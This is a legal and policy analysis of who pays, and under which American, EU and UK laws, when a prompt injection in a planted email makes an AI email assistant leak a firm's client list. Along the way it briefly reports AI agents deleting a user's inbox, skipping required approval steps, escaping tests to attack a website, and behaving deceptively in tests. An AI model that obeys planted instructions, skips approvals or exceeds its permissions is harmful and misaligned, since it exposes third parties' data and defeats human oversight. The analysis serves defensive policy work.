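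A typical cyber insurance policy pays to investigate a breach, notify the people affected and defend against their claims. Whether it covers a prompt injection depends on the wording. A policy that covers any unauthorized disclosure of personal data would probably apply. If the policy instead requires unauthorized access to a computer, the insurer could argue that the assistant had permission to open the mailbox.

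Courts have disagreed about whether crime insurance covers losses when criminals use email to trick employees into sending money. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled that the loss was covered because the fraudsters had manipulated how the company's email system displayed the sender. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), another ruled that it was not, because the email was only one step toward payments that employees had authorized. An AI agent hijacked by prompt injection resembles both the manipulated system and the deceived employee, which leaves coverage uncertain. Some insurers have tried to remove that uncertainty. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording that expressly covers security failures caused by AI.

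Technology errors and omissions insurance is more relevant for the platform because it covers claims that a product's failure caused a customer financial loss. But these policies often exclude liability that the company took on only by contract. A platform that offered a generous indemnity to win a large customer might therefore have to pay it from its own funds.

General liability insurance is the least likely to help. It mainly covers physical injury and damage to tangible property, and the standard American form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property. It also covers publishing material that violates someone's privacy, but insurers have commonly excluded data breaches from that coverage since 2014.

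In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and privacy claims that arise from generative AI. This changes little for a leaked client list, which most of these policies already excluded. It matters more for the client whom a stalker attacks, because that client has the strongest tort claim and the defendant might now have no general liability insurance to pay it. The insurer W. R. Berkley has also drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, which it can add to some errors and omissions policies.

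### Why insurers struggle to price it

According to Li, pricing is difficult because agents behave unpredictably and leave sparse records. When an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, it wasn't easy to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

Shared defaults also let one attack hit many policyholders at once. Suppose a planted email works at 1% of the platform's 100,000 firms, and the clients of each affected firm together lose $20,000. The losses would total $20 million, nearly the platform's annual revenue of $24 million, and a policy with a $5 million limit would cover only a quarter of them. The firms' own contract claims would be capped at $240,000 in total, so the platform would mainly need insurance against claims by people who never accepted its terms.

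The cap also limits what the firms' insurers can recover. After paying a claim, an insurer can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, but it has only the rights its policyholder had. If the firm could recover only $240 from the platform, its insurer can recover no more than that. Insurance then spreads the loss among the platform's customers and other policyholders, while the platform, which chose the default, pays little of it.

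### Do insurers check permission settings?

Some newer insurance products depend on tests of the AI system. Armilla, whose cover is backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before insuring against the risk that it performs worse than expected. This kind of policy suits losses from a model that becomes less accurate, but a leak through a permissive default fits it less easily, because the assistant may be working exactly as it did in the assessment.

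The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that combines audits with insurance for agents, comes closer to checking permissions. Its AIUC-1 standard includes adversarial testing, limits on what an agent can access and restrictions on unsafe tool calls. This is the clearest evidence that anyone in the insurance market looks at permission settings. There is little public evidence that ordinary cyber insurers ask small firms about these settings, or that a stricter default lowers the premium.

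Cyber insurers have asked about other security settings. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misrepresented its use of multi-factor authentication. The company agreed to the cancellation.

Similar questions about agents would be risky for a firm that answers them by checking a settings page. It might tell its insurer that the assistant always needs approval before acting, when the software sometimes skips that step, as Claude did in Michael and Roesner's tests. In many states, an insurer can cancel a policy over an important misstatement even if the customer made it honestly, so the firm could lose its coverage because the platform's software didn't follow its own setting.

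## What can victims recover under European law?

The clients on the leaked list would probably recover more in the European Union than in most American states. Their claim would rest on data protection law. The EU's new product liability rules make it much easier to sue over defective software, but they don't cover a leak.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable to individuals for defective products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. A correction in May, the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), changed that date from 9 December.

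Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a "substantial modification or update" may bring one under the new rules. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, an update counts under the Directive only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. If the platform launched a read-only email assistant in 2025 and updated it in 2027 to send mail by default, that update would probably qualify, while a routine bug fix wouldn't.

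The Directive's steps are easiest to follow in the case where a stalker finds a client's address on the leaked list and attacks them, because the Directive clearly covers physical injury.

The Directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud by subscription, so this client wouldn't have to argue about whether the assistant qualifies. The Directive doesn't count information as a product, but the client's complaint is about software that could send the list to anyone.

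European product liability law exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. OpenClaw might qualify, though a company that built it into a paid product would be liable for its defects. Charging for software makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian software developer, doubts in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool on a company's website would escape liability.

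The platform is liable as the manufacturer if it developed the assistant or, as ActuIA points out, sells it under its own brand. If the platform is outside the EU, the client can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU. The firm normally isn't a manufacturer, because it only uses the assistant.

A connector maker or model developer is also liable if its defective component made the assistant defective and the platform controlled the integration. A platform controls the integration if it presents the connector as part of its own product, but merely making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands isn't enough. A platform that only supports the Model Context Protocol would therefore have a better defense than one that ships with a built-in mailbox connector. Even when a platform only supports the protocol, courts must consider how other products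 could foreseeably affect the assistant.

### The defect test

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and the victim doesn't have to propose a reasonable alternative design. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the platform presented the assistant, how people would foreseeably use it and whether it met relevant cybersecurity requirements.

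Under the Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes mistakes that people make because they aren't concentrating. A platform would therefore struggle to defend a permission design that depended on an employee carefully reading dozens of approval prompts a day.

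The platform can rely on a different provision, under which a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists. A rival's stricter default would be useful evidence of what the public can expect, but it wouldn't prove a defect by itself.

### Evidence and presumptions

The client would next need evidence that only the platform has, such as its test results and its reasons for choosing the default. Once the client has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The platform may have to compile information it already holds into new documents.

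Mandatory disclosure is a major change in countries where litigants traditionally get little evidence from their opponents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that it could extend to messages from a company's in-house lawyers, which many member states don't treat as privileged. Enforcement will vary. Finland's draft law, for example, rules out fines for ignoring a disclosure order, according to Covington (2025). But a platform that withholds evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective, which may be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

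The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which could include rules under the Cyber Resilience Act. The same applies if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The client would argue that an assistant malfunctions just as obviously when an employee asks for a summary and it emails the client list to a stranger. The platform would reply that the software did only what its default allowed. This reply might defeat the presumption, but it would also confirm the client's complaint about the design.

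Another presumption is particularly useful against AI companies. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the model works. Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier threshold than "excessive difficulties", but Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits this, since it generally bars countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

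The platform can rebut all of these presumptions. They may also do little to help the injured client prove causation, because the hard part is showing that the stalker got the address from this leak. That is an ordinary question of fact that has little to do with how a language model works.

### The attacker's share

Under article 13, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The recitals mention someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is close to what happens in the email example. If the injured client's medical bills and lost income come to €50,000, the platform owes the full amount. In Texas, the client could lose whatever share of that amount jurors assigned to the attacker.

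The firm's carelessness in leaving the default unchanged doesn't reduce the client's claim either. A court can reduce compensation only for the fault of the injured person or someone for whom that person is responsible. A consumer who approved a plainly suspicious message might therefore receive less.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect. Finland's draft law doesn't offer this defense. Even where the defense is available, it would rarely work for prompt injection, because a platform that argues that nobody can fix the problem admits that the problem is known.

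### Why the Directive doesn't cover a leak

So far, the client's claim has depended on the stalker's attack. Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes

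A leak is none of these, and recital 20 expressly distinguishes leaked data from destroyed or corrupted data. Under recital 24, purely financial loss and privacy infringements don't trigger liability by themselves. Clients who lost €800 to fraud or spent €120 on credit monitoring therefore have no claim under the Directive.

A firm can't claim under the Directive, which protects only natural persons. If a prompt injection made an assistant delete a consumer's only copies of family photographs, the consumer could claim the cost of recovering them. A sole trader couldn't claim for a lost address book of friends and customers, because the Directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work.

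A leak is most likely to qualify by causing psychological harm. A client could claim for an anxiety disorder that needs treatment, but not for worry alone. Covington reports that the Dutch draft doesn't expressly require medical recognition, so Dutch courts might set a different threshold.

### Which countries have adopted it?

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states must pass theirs by 9 December 2026. By August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

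Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, which brings the total to at least four. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989, and expects courts to decide when a software error justifies compensation. Austria's consultation ended on 12 November, and Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament as of 4 December.

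If a country misses the deadline for adopting a directive into national law, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, and the victim might be able to sue the state for the delay. Neither is a good substitute for a clear national rule that software is a product.

### Compensation under the GDPR

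The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does cover leaks and already applies throughout the EU. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for material or non-material damage when a controller or processor infringes the regulation. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The firm is the controller of its client list, and the platform is normally the firm's processor if the platform handles the mailbox on its own servers.

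Article 32 of the GDPR requires both the controller and the processor to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking account of current technology and cost. Article 25 requires the controller to process, by default, only the personal data needed for each purpose, and this duty covers who can access the data. An assistant that summarizes a firm's mail, for example, doesn't need permission to send the firm's client list to outsiders.

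But article 25 binds only controllers, and a recital merely encourages software makers to consider data protection in their designs. The firm must therefore answer for a default that the platform chose.

The leading case on leaks is C-340/21, *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023. It followed a cyberattack on Bulgaria's revenue agency that affected more than six million people (Dissent, 2023, *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That Fear May Constitute*). The Court held that a successful attack neither proves that security was inadequate nor excuses the controller. The controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate, as PYMNTS's *The GDPR As a Cyber Risk Management System* explains.

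This helps the clients considerably because they don't have to show what the firm should have done. The firm has to justify connecting an assistant that could email anyone without approval, which will be difficult if a stricter setting was available and took two minutes to turn on. A small firm could reasonably say that it relied on a reputable supplier, but that may not be enough, since the GDPR also requires controllers to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

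### How much is fear worth?

The Court also held in C-340/21 that fear of misuse can itself be non-material damage. The national court must check that the fear is well founded in the circumstances. The damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the claimant must prove actual damage, not just an infringement.

In C-687/21, a worker at an electronics store gave a customer's documents to the wrong person. The Court ruled that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse didn't justify compensation, according to National Law Review's *Compensation under GDPR*. The clients in the email example have a better claim, because a stranger deliberately extracted the list and still has it.

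Courts disagree about whether a victim needs to prove fear. Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats mere loss of control over personal data as damage, and repeated this in November 2025 in a case about music streaming data published on the darknet, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). However, the firm's earlier article, *Loss of control over personal data* (2025), interprets the EU Court of Justice's rulings to mean that losing control can cause damage, such as anxiety, but isn't damage in itself.

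The amounts are usually small. In a 2024 case about data scraped from Facebook, the German court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for users' loss of control over their data. According to *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages* (Arpali, 2026), it is unsettled how these sums should be set and whether an apology can count as full compensation.

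Suppose the firm is German and, as in the American example, 110 of its 500 clients lose a total of €20,000 to fraud and monitoring costs. If every client also receives €100 for loss of control, the total rises to €70,000. Of that, €39,000 goes to the 390 clients who suffered no financial loss and who would probably receive nothing in an American federal court. If the court instead required proof of fear, and only 100 clients provided it, the total would fall to €30,000.

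### When the platform is neither controller nor processor

Either the firm or the platform can owe the clients the whole sum under article 82 of the GDPR if both were responsible for the damage. But the platform, as a processor, has narrower liability than the firm, which is the controller. The clients would have to show that the platform broke a duty the GDPR places on processors, such as the security duty in article 32, or acted outside the firm's instructions.

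They have a fair argument on both grounds. The platform knew about prompt injection and could easily have required approval for new addresses, and nobody at the firm instructed it to send the list. The platform would answer that the firm's instructions included the permissions it accepted at setup. It could add that C-340/21 put the burden of proof on a controller, partly because the GDPR requires controllers to show that they comply. Whether a processor bears the same burden is less certain.

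If the assistant ran entirely on the firm's own computers and the platform never received any mail, the platform would probably be neither a controller nor a processor, so the clients would have no claim against it under article 82. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help them either, because it excludes leaks. OpenClaw's developers and the makers of connectors that customers run themselves could be in this position. Even if they chose the permission that made the leak possible, the clients' claim under EU data protection law would still be against the firm.

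The clients could argue that the platform's maker counts as a controller under a broad reading of the term. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that an organization running a Facebook page shared control of the data Facebook collected from visitors, even though it received only anonymous statistics. A platform that sets what an agent can send also influences how the firm processes data. But the page's operator had used Facebook's processing for its own purposes. A software maker that never handles the mail has no comparable use for the firm's processing, so the argument would probably fail.

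That leaves national negligence law, which the Directive preserves. French law generally lets victims recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. German law usually doesn't, unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect the victim or deliberately caused the harm in an unconscionable way. The outcome could therefore depend on the country, much as it depends on the state in America.

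The table compares the two EU laws as they apply to a hosted email assistant. It assumes a court finds that the default is defective and that the defendant infringed the GDPR.

| Claimant and harm | Product Liability Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Client: loss of control over data | No | Yes in Germany; elsewhere may need proof of fear or other harm |
| Client: well-founded fear of misuse | No | Yes |
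| Client: fraud using the leaked details | No | Yes, if the leak caused it |
| Client: diagnosed psychological illness | Yes | Yes |
| Client: injury by a stalker | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer: assistant deletes private photographs | Yes, if restoring them costs money | Possibly |
| Firm: clients leave | No | No |
| Firm: assistant deletes business records | No | No |

The firm has no claim under either law. It also faces claims from its clients, and would have to rely on its contract to recover from the platform.

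### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. The proposal would have made it easier to sue under national fault-based rules, mainly through disclosure of evidence and a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped the clients only modestly. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk AI systems, which an ordinary email assistant isn't. For other systems, a court would have presumed causation only if it considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also left each country to decide which losses to compensate, so German law would still have excluded most purely financial losses.

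On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive withdrawn liability rules for AI. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new law that also covers AI systems during development and testing.

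Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also said that the Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. The division isn't entirely along party lines. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute includes Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

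The new Product Liability Directive already covers AI software that injures someone, which weakens Van Sparrentak's charger comparison. Her point about testing is stronger, because a manufacturer isn't liable under the Directive for a product it never placed on the market or put into service. That could exclude agents that escape from a company's own tests, as OpenAI's did before they attacked Hugging Face.

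The AI Act mainly regulates what companies do and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation, although Kokalari is right that more rules would burden companies. For the email assistant, the gap in protection is narrower than either side suggests. A law could close much of it by making software makers liable for leaks their defaults cause, even if they never handle the data.

### The United Kingdom

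The United Kingdom still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the EU's old rules. The Act covers "goods", which may not include software sold without a physical product, and it doesn't compensate purely financial losses. In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing whether the Act suits digital products and AI. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new EU Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A client injured after a leak might therefore have a clearer claim in Belfast than in London.

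For the leak itself, British clients would rely on the UK's version of the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had mailed police officers' benefit statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the officers' claims didn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but that any fear of misuse had to be well founded. Large group claims are harder. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because it sought the same sum for everyone without proving that each person had suffered damage. That case concerned an older statute, but a platform facing thousands of small claims would cite the ruling.

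## What do secure-by-default rules require of platforms?

Regulators can require safer settings before anyone loses data, whereas a victim can claim compensation only after a leak. A platform that ignored such a rule would also find a later lawsuit harder to defend.

The table applies five laws to the email assistant, assuming that it runs on the platform's servers and that the firm opens it in a web browser.

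| Law | Rule on defaults | Covers this assistant? | Main duties apply from | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Secure-by-default configuration | No, though it covers an installed version | 11 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU AI Act, article 15 | None, but high-risk systems must resist attacks | Only if it has a high-risk purpose | 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses | Mainly national authorities |
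| UK product security law | No shared default passwords | No, only physical devices | April 2024 | Office for Product Safety and Standards |
| California connected-device law | Reasonable security, including for default passwords | No, only physical devices | January 2020 | State and local government lawyers |
| US FTC Act, section 5 | None, but an insecure default can be an unfair practice | Yes | Already in force | Federal Trade Commission |

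### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Annex I, reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements* (2025), requires manufacturers to supply these products "with a secure by default configuration". A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product, so a platform that sells the same assistant to 100,000 firms can't opt out through its standard terms.

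The Act doesn't list secure settings for an AI agent, but Annex I requires products to limit their attack surface, prevent unauthorized access and process only the data they need for their purpose. An assistant that can email a whole client list to any stranger seems hard to reconcile with those requirements, but no authority has yet applied them to an agent's permissions.

Cost matters much less here than in an American design defect case. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under guidance the European Commission published in July, manufacturers must judge risks against a regulatory threshold rather than by their own costs, commercial strategy or risk tolerance. A low chance of leaks would still help the platform's case, but the few dollars a year of employee time spent on approval prompts would not.

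The guidance also weakens the argument that nobody can fix prompt injection. It says that some risk will always remain, but that a manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose if available measures can't deal with a risk adequately. For the email assistant, that could mean no longer sending messages to strangers unattended.

Annex I also bans selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, this might rule out every agent that reads outside text, since attackers can sometimes fool any of them. A more workable reading considers the whole product, because CMS defines an exploitable vulnerability as one an adversary could effectively use under practical conditions. An attacker who fools a model has much less to exploit if the model can't send anything out.

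### Does the Act cover a cloud-hosted agent?

Whether the Act covers an assistant depends on where its software runs. The guidance, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, excludes software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user". The Act therefore doesn't normally cover an assistant that customers use only through a browser. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it does cover phone apps and browser extensions, because customers install them on their own devices.

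If a platform ships an installed app, the Act can also cover the platform's servers. It covers "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the processing software, or had it designed, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without that processing. DLA Piper (2026) gives the similar example of an installed component that works only with the vendor's servers, and says the Act may cover both.

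The Act could thus cover an email assistant when an employee uses the phone app but not when she opens it in a browser. If both versions share one permission default on the platform's servers, browser customers might benefit from the rule even though it doesn't formally protect them. A platform could also drop the app to avoid the Act.

The Act would probably not cover a model that the platform rents, since it excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The platform would still have to consider the rented model in its own risk assessment. The Act more clearly covers Cursor's code editor because developers install it. Much like the Product Liability Directive, the Act exempts free software such as OpenClaw from its manufacturer rules unless someone monetizes it.

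Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers medium-sized and large cloud providers. It requires them to manage risks to their own networks and services, but has no equivalent of the rule on secure default configurations. This leaves a gap for agents that customers use only through a browser.

### Reporting and enforcement

Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). They must notify a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, and send more details within 72 hours. Lewis Silkin notes that these duties also cover products sold before the Act's main rules apply.

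The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition is broader than many bug bounty rules, which exclude harm an agent does with permissions it already had. If criminals were stealing data through an installed assistant's permissive default, the platform would struggle to escape its reporting duty by calling the behavior intended. A researcher's demonstration on test data wouldn't trigger that duty, because nobody has maliciously exploited the weakness.

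Addleshaw Goddard explains that a platform must report a vulnerability in a third-party component, such as a connector, only if attackers have exploited it in the platform's own product. Otherwise, the platform must still deal with the vulnerability and tell the component's maintainer about it if the maintainer doesn't already know.

The main duties, including the rule on defaults, apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Products on the market before then are exempt from most of these duties until the manufacturer makes a substantial modification. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of updates that materially change data flows in ways the original risk assessment didn't foresee. The update in the earlier example, which let a read-only assistant send mail, might also qualify.

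Most manufacturers will certify their own products. CMS lists standalone browsers and software for managing privileged access among the products that face stricter checks. Makers of these products can self-certify only if they apply a recognized standard or certification scheme. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. A browser with a built-in agent would probably fall into this group, while an ordinary email assistant would not.

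National market surveillance authorities will enforce the Act, according to the European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*. They can order a manufacturer to fix or withdraw a product. Fines for breaking the essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

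Platforms may not know exactly what counts as a secure configuration until shortly before the deadline. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Under the timetable in cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, standards bodies were to finish the two core standards, on secure development and vulnerability handling, by 31 October 2026. The last general standards are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties start.

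### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit vulnerabilities to change their behavior. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which fits prompt injection well. The article sets no rule about permissions, but a provider would have trouble explaining how a system resists attack if its default permissions let an attacker extract its data with one planted email.

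Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act clearly covers hosted systems, but its article 15 duties apply only to systems whose purpose makes them high-risk. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, so an agent sold for ranking job applications would be high-risk and a general email assistant would not. If a firm used its email assistant to rank applicants, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the article 15 duties, even though the platform had chosen the permission default.

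These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that year to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. If the Cyber Resilience Act covers a provider's product, the provider can generally meet the cybersecurity part of article 15 by complying with that Act. Orrick reports that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the two laws interact.

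### Laws against shared default passwords

British and Californian lawmakers have already banned shipping internet-connected devices with a shared default password. Makers of routers and cameras used to put the same password on thousands of devices, and many owners never changed it. In 2016 the Mirai malware tried about 60 common factory logins on devices across the internet, took over those that accepted one, and used them to knock websites offline.

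Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations require each consumer device to have a unique password or let the owner set one. Sellers must also publish a way to report security problems and say how long they will supply updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

California's law requires "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to from outside their local network meets this standard if the manufacturer gives each unit a unique password or makes the owner create a new login before using it. The law gives victims no right to sue and doesn't make manufacturers responsible for unaffiliated software that owners choose to add.

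Neither law applies to an AI agent sold only as software, but both show that a legislature can regulate a default without dictating the rest of the product's design. An inspector can check a password rule by comparing the default passwords on two devices. A similar rule for agents might ban sending private data to an address that no person has approved, and an inspector could test it by planting an email that tells the agent to do so. This rule would be harder to write because a customer-support agent has to answer strangers, whose addresses no one has approved, while a device never needs to share its password with other devices.

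### The FTC's unfairness power

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair and deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

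The FTC has used this power against defaults before. In 2011 it sued FrostWire over an Android file-sharing app that, by default, began publishing users' photos, videos and documents as soon as they installed it. The FTC alleged that this design was unfair because users were likely to expose their files without realizing it, and the settlement barred FrostWire from using such defaults.

The 2016 case against the router maker ASUS is similar. ASUS routers let customers plug in a hard drive and reach their files over the internet. One feature's default settings opened the drive to anyone online, and ASUS didn't explain this to customers. The complaint also described security bugs and a preset login with "admin" as both username and password. Hackers gained access to more than 12,900 customers' drives. ASUS settled and agreed to 20 years of independent security audits.

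The FTC had less success against D-Link, which it accused in 2017 of selling insecure routers and cameras, some with built-in login details that owners couldn't change. A federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified anyone whose data had been exposed. He allowed the FTC to amend the claim, but it pursued its deception claims instead and settled in 2019. The FTC could face the same problem with agent platforms, because most known prompt injection leaks are demonstrations by researchers.

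Under these precedents, the FTC could bring a plausible case over the email assistant if a real attacker had taken client lists from many firms. The FTC treats small businesses as consumers, and the firms' clients would count too. The platform would say that the firms could have changed the setting. The FTC could reply, as it did in FrostWire's case, that people can't reasonably avoid a danger they don't know about. The third condition might be the hardest to meet, since many customers value an assistant that works unattended. But as in a design defect case, only the benefits that the permissive default adds over a stricter one should count.

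Any order would have to be specific. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to run a reasonable security program, because the order didn't prohibit any particular practice. An order to require approval for new addresses would avoid that problem.

Victims would probably get little money. They can't sue under section 5, and the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC can't use its usual route to federal court to win refunds for them. A first violation of section 5 usually doesn't lead to a fine. The FTC's main power is to impose an order that lasts for years and then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

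On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it can use before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, in demands of more than 50 pages each. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

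The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. Neither Curi nor CBS News mentions permission defaults, so the investigation may never deal with them. The request for marketing materials could still matter, because the FTC can bring a deception case if a company advertised its agent as safer than it was. The FTC wouldn't have to prove that the default itself was unfair.

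### What security agencies advise

Guidance describes agents in more detail than any of these laws does. In their May 2026 guide, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organizations never to grant agents "broad or unrestricted access" and to use them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. A firm that followed this advice strictly might not connect an assistant to its main mailbox.

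Under the heading "Secure by default", the agencies recommend that agents be "fail-safe by default", meaning that an agent stops and asks a person when it is uncertain. That wouldn't reliably prevent the email leak, because a model that has accepted a planted instruction may not be uncertain about it. Two other recommendations fit the leak better. The agencies want people to review actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, including sending data out of a network, and they want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when approval is necessary.

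The guide's section on defaults is addressed to both vendors and operators. It doesn't say which of them should choose an agent's initial permissions, or what a vendor should leave switched off. If a vendor ships an agent with broad access and the operator accepts it, each can say that the other failed to follow the advice.

Some of the same agencies were clearer about ordinary software. In their 2023 guidance on secure design, they told manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to replace "hardening guides", which show customers how to secure a product after they buy it, with "loosening guides", which explain the risks of relaxing secure default settings. Under that approach, OpenClaw's stricter configuration would be its default, and its documentation would explain how to grant broader access.

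The UK government's 2025 code of practice for AI security comes closer to a rule on permissions. Under it, developers and system operators should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and should assess the risks. The code is voluntary and also assigns the task to two parties, but it explicitly includes developers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its advice on securing AI agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information on how to protect agents from threats such as indirect prompt injection and how to limit their access. In February the center launched an agent standards initiative, and another NIST center proposed a project on how organizations should identify agents and authorize their actions. NIST is also adapting its general catalog of security controls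 to AI agents. It can't force private platforms to follow its advice, so the effect will depend on whether customers, legislators and courts adopt it.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and data before deployment and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people can come to trust an agent too much, and recommends checking whether their oversight still works. This advice is useful because testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely refused dangerous commands. The framework is voluntary and mainly addresses organizations that deploy agents, so it too leaves much of the work to the platform's customers.

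### How a rule becomes liability

In American product liability law, section 4 of the Restatement treats a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. Jurors may consider a product's compliance, but they can still find it defective, because lawmakers often set minimum standards and a standard can fall behind what manufacturers are able to do.

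Negligence law has a similar doctrine, negligence per se. In many states, violating a statute without an excuse counts as carelessness if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. Other states treat the violation as evidence for jurors to weigh. The client must still prove that the violation caused the leak and that the law compensates the loss.

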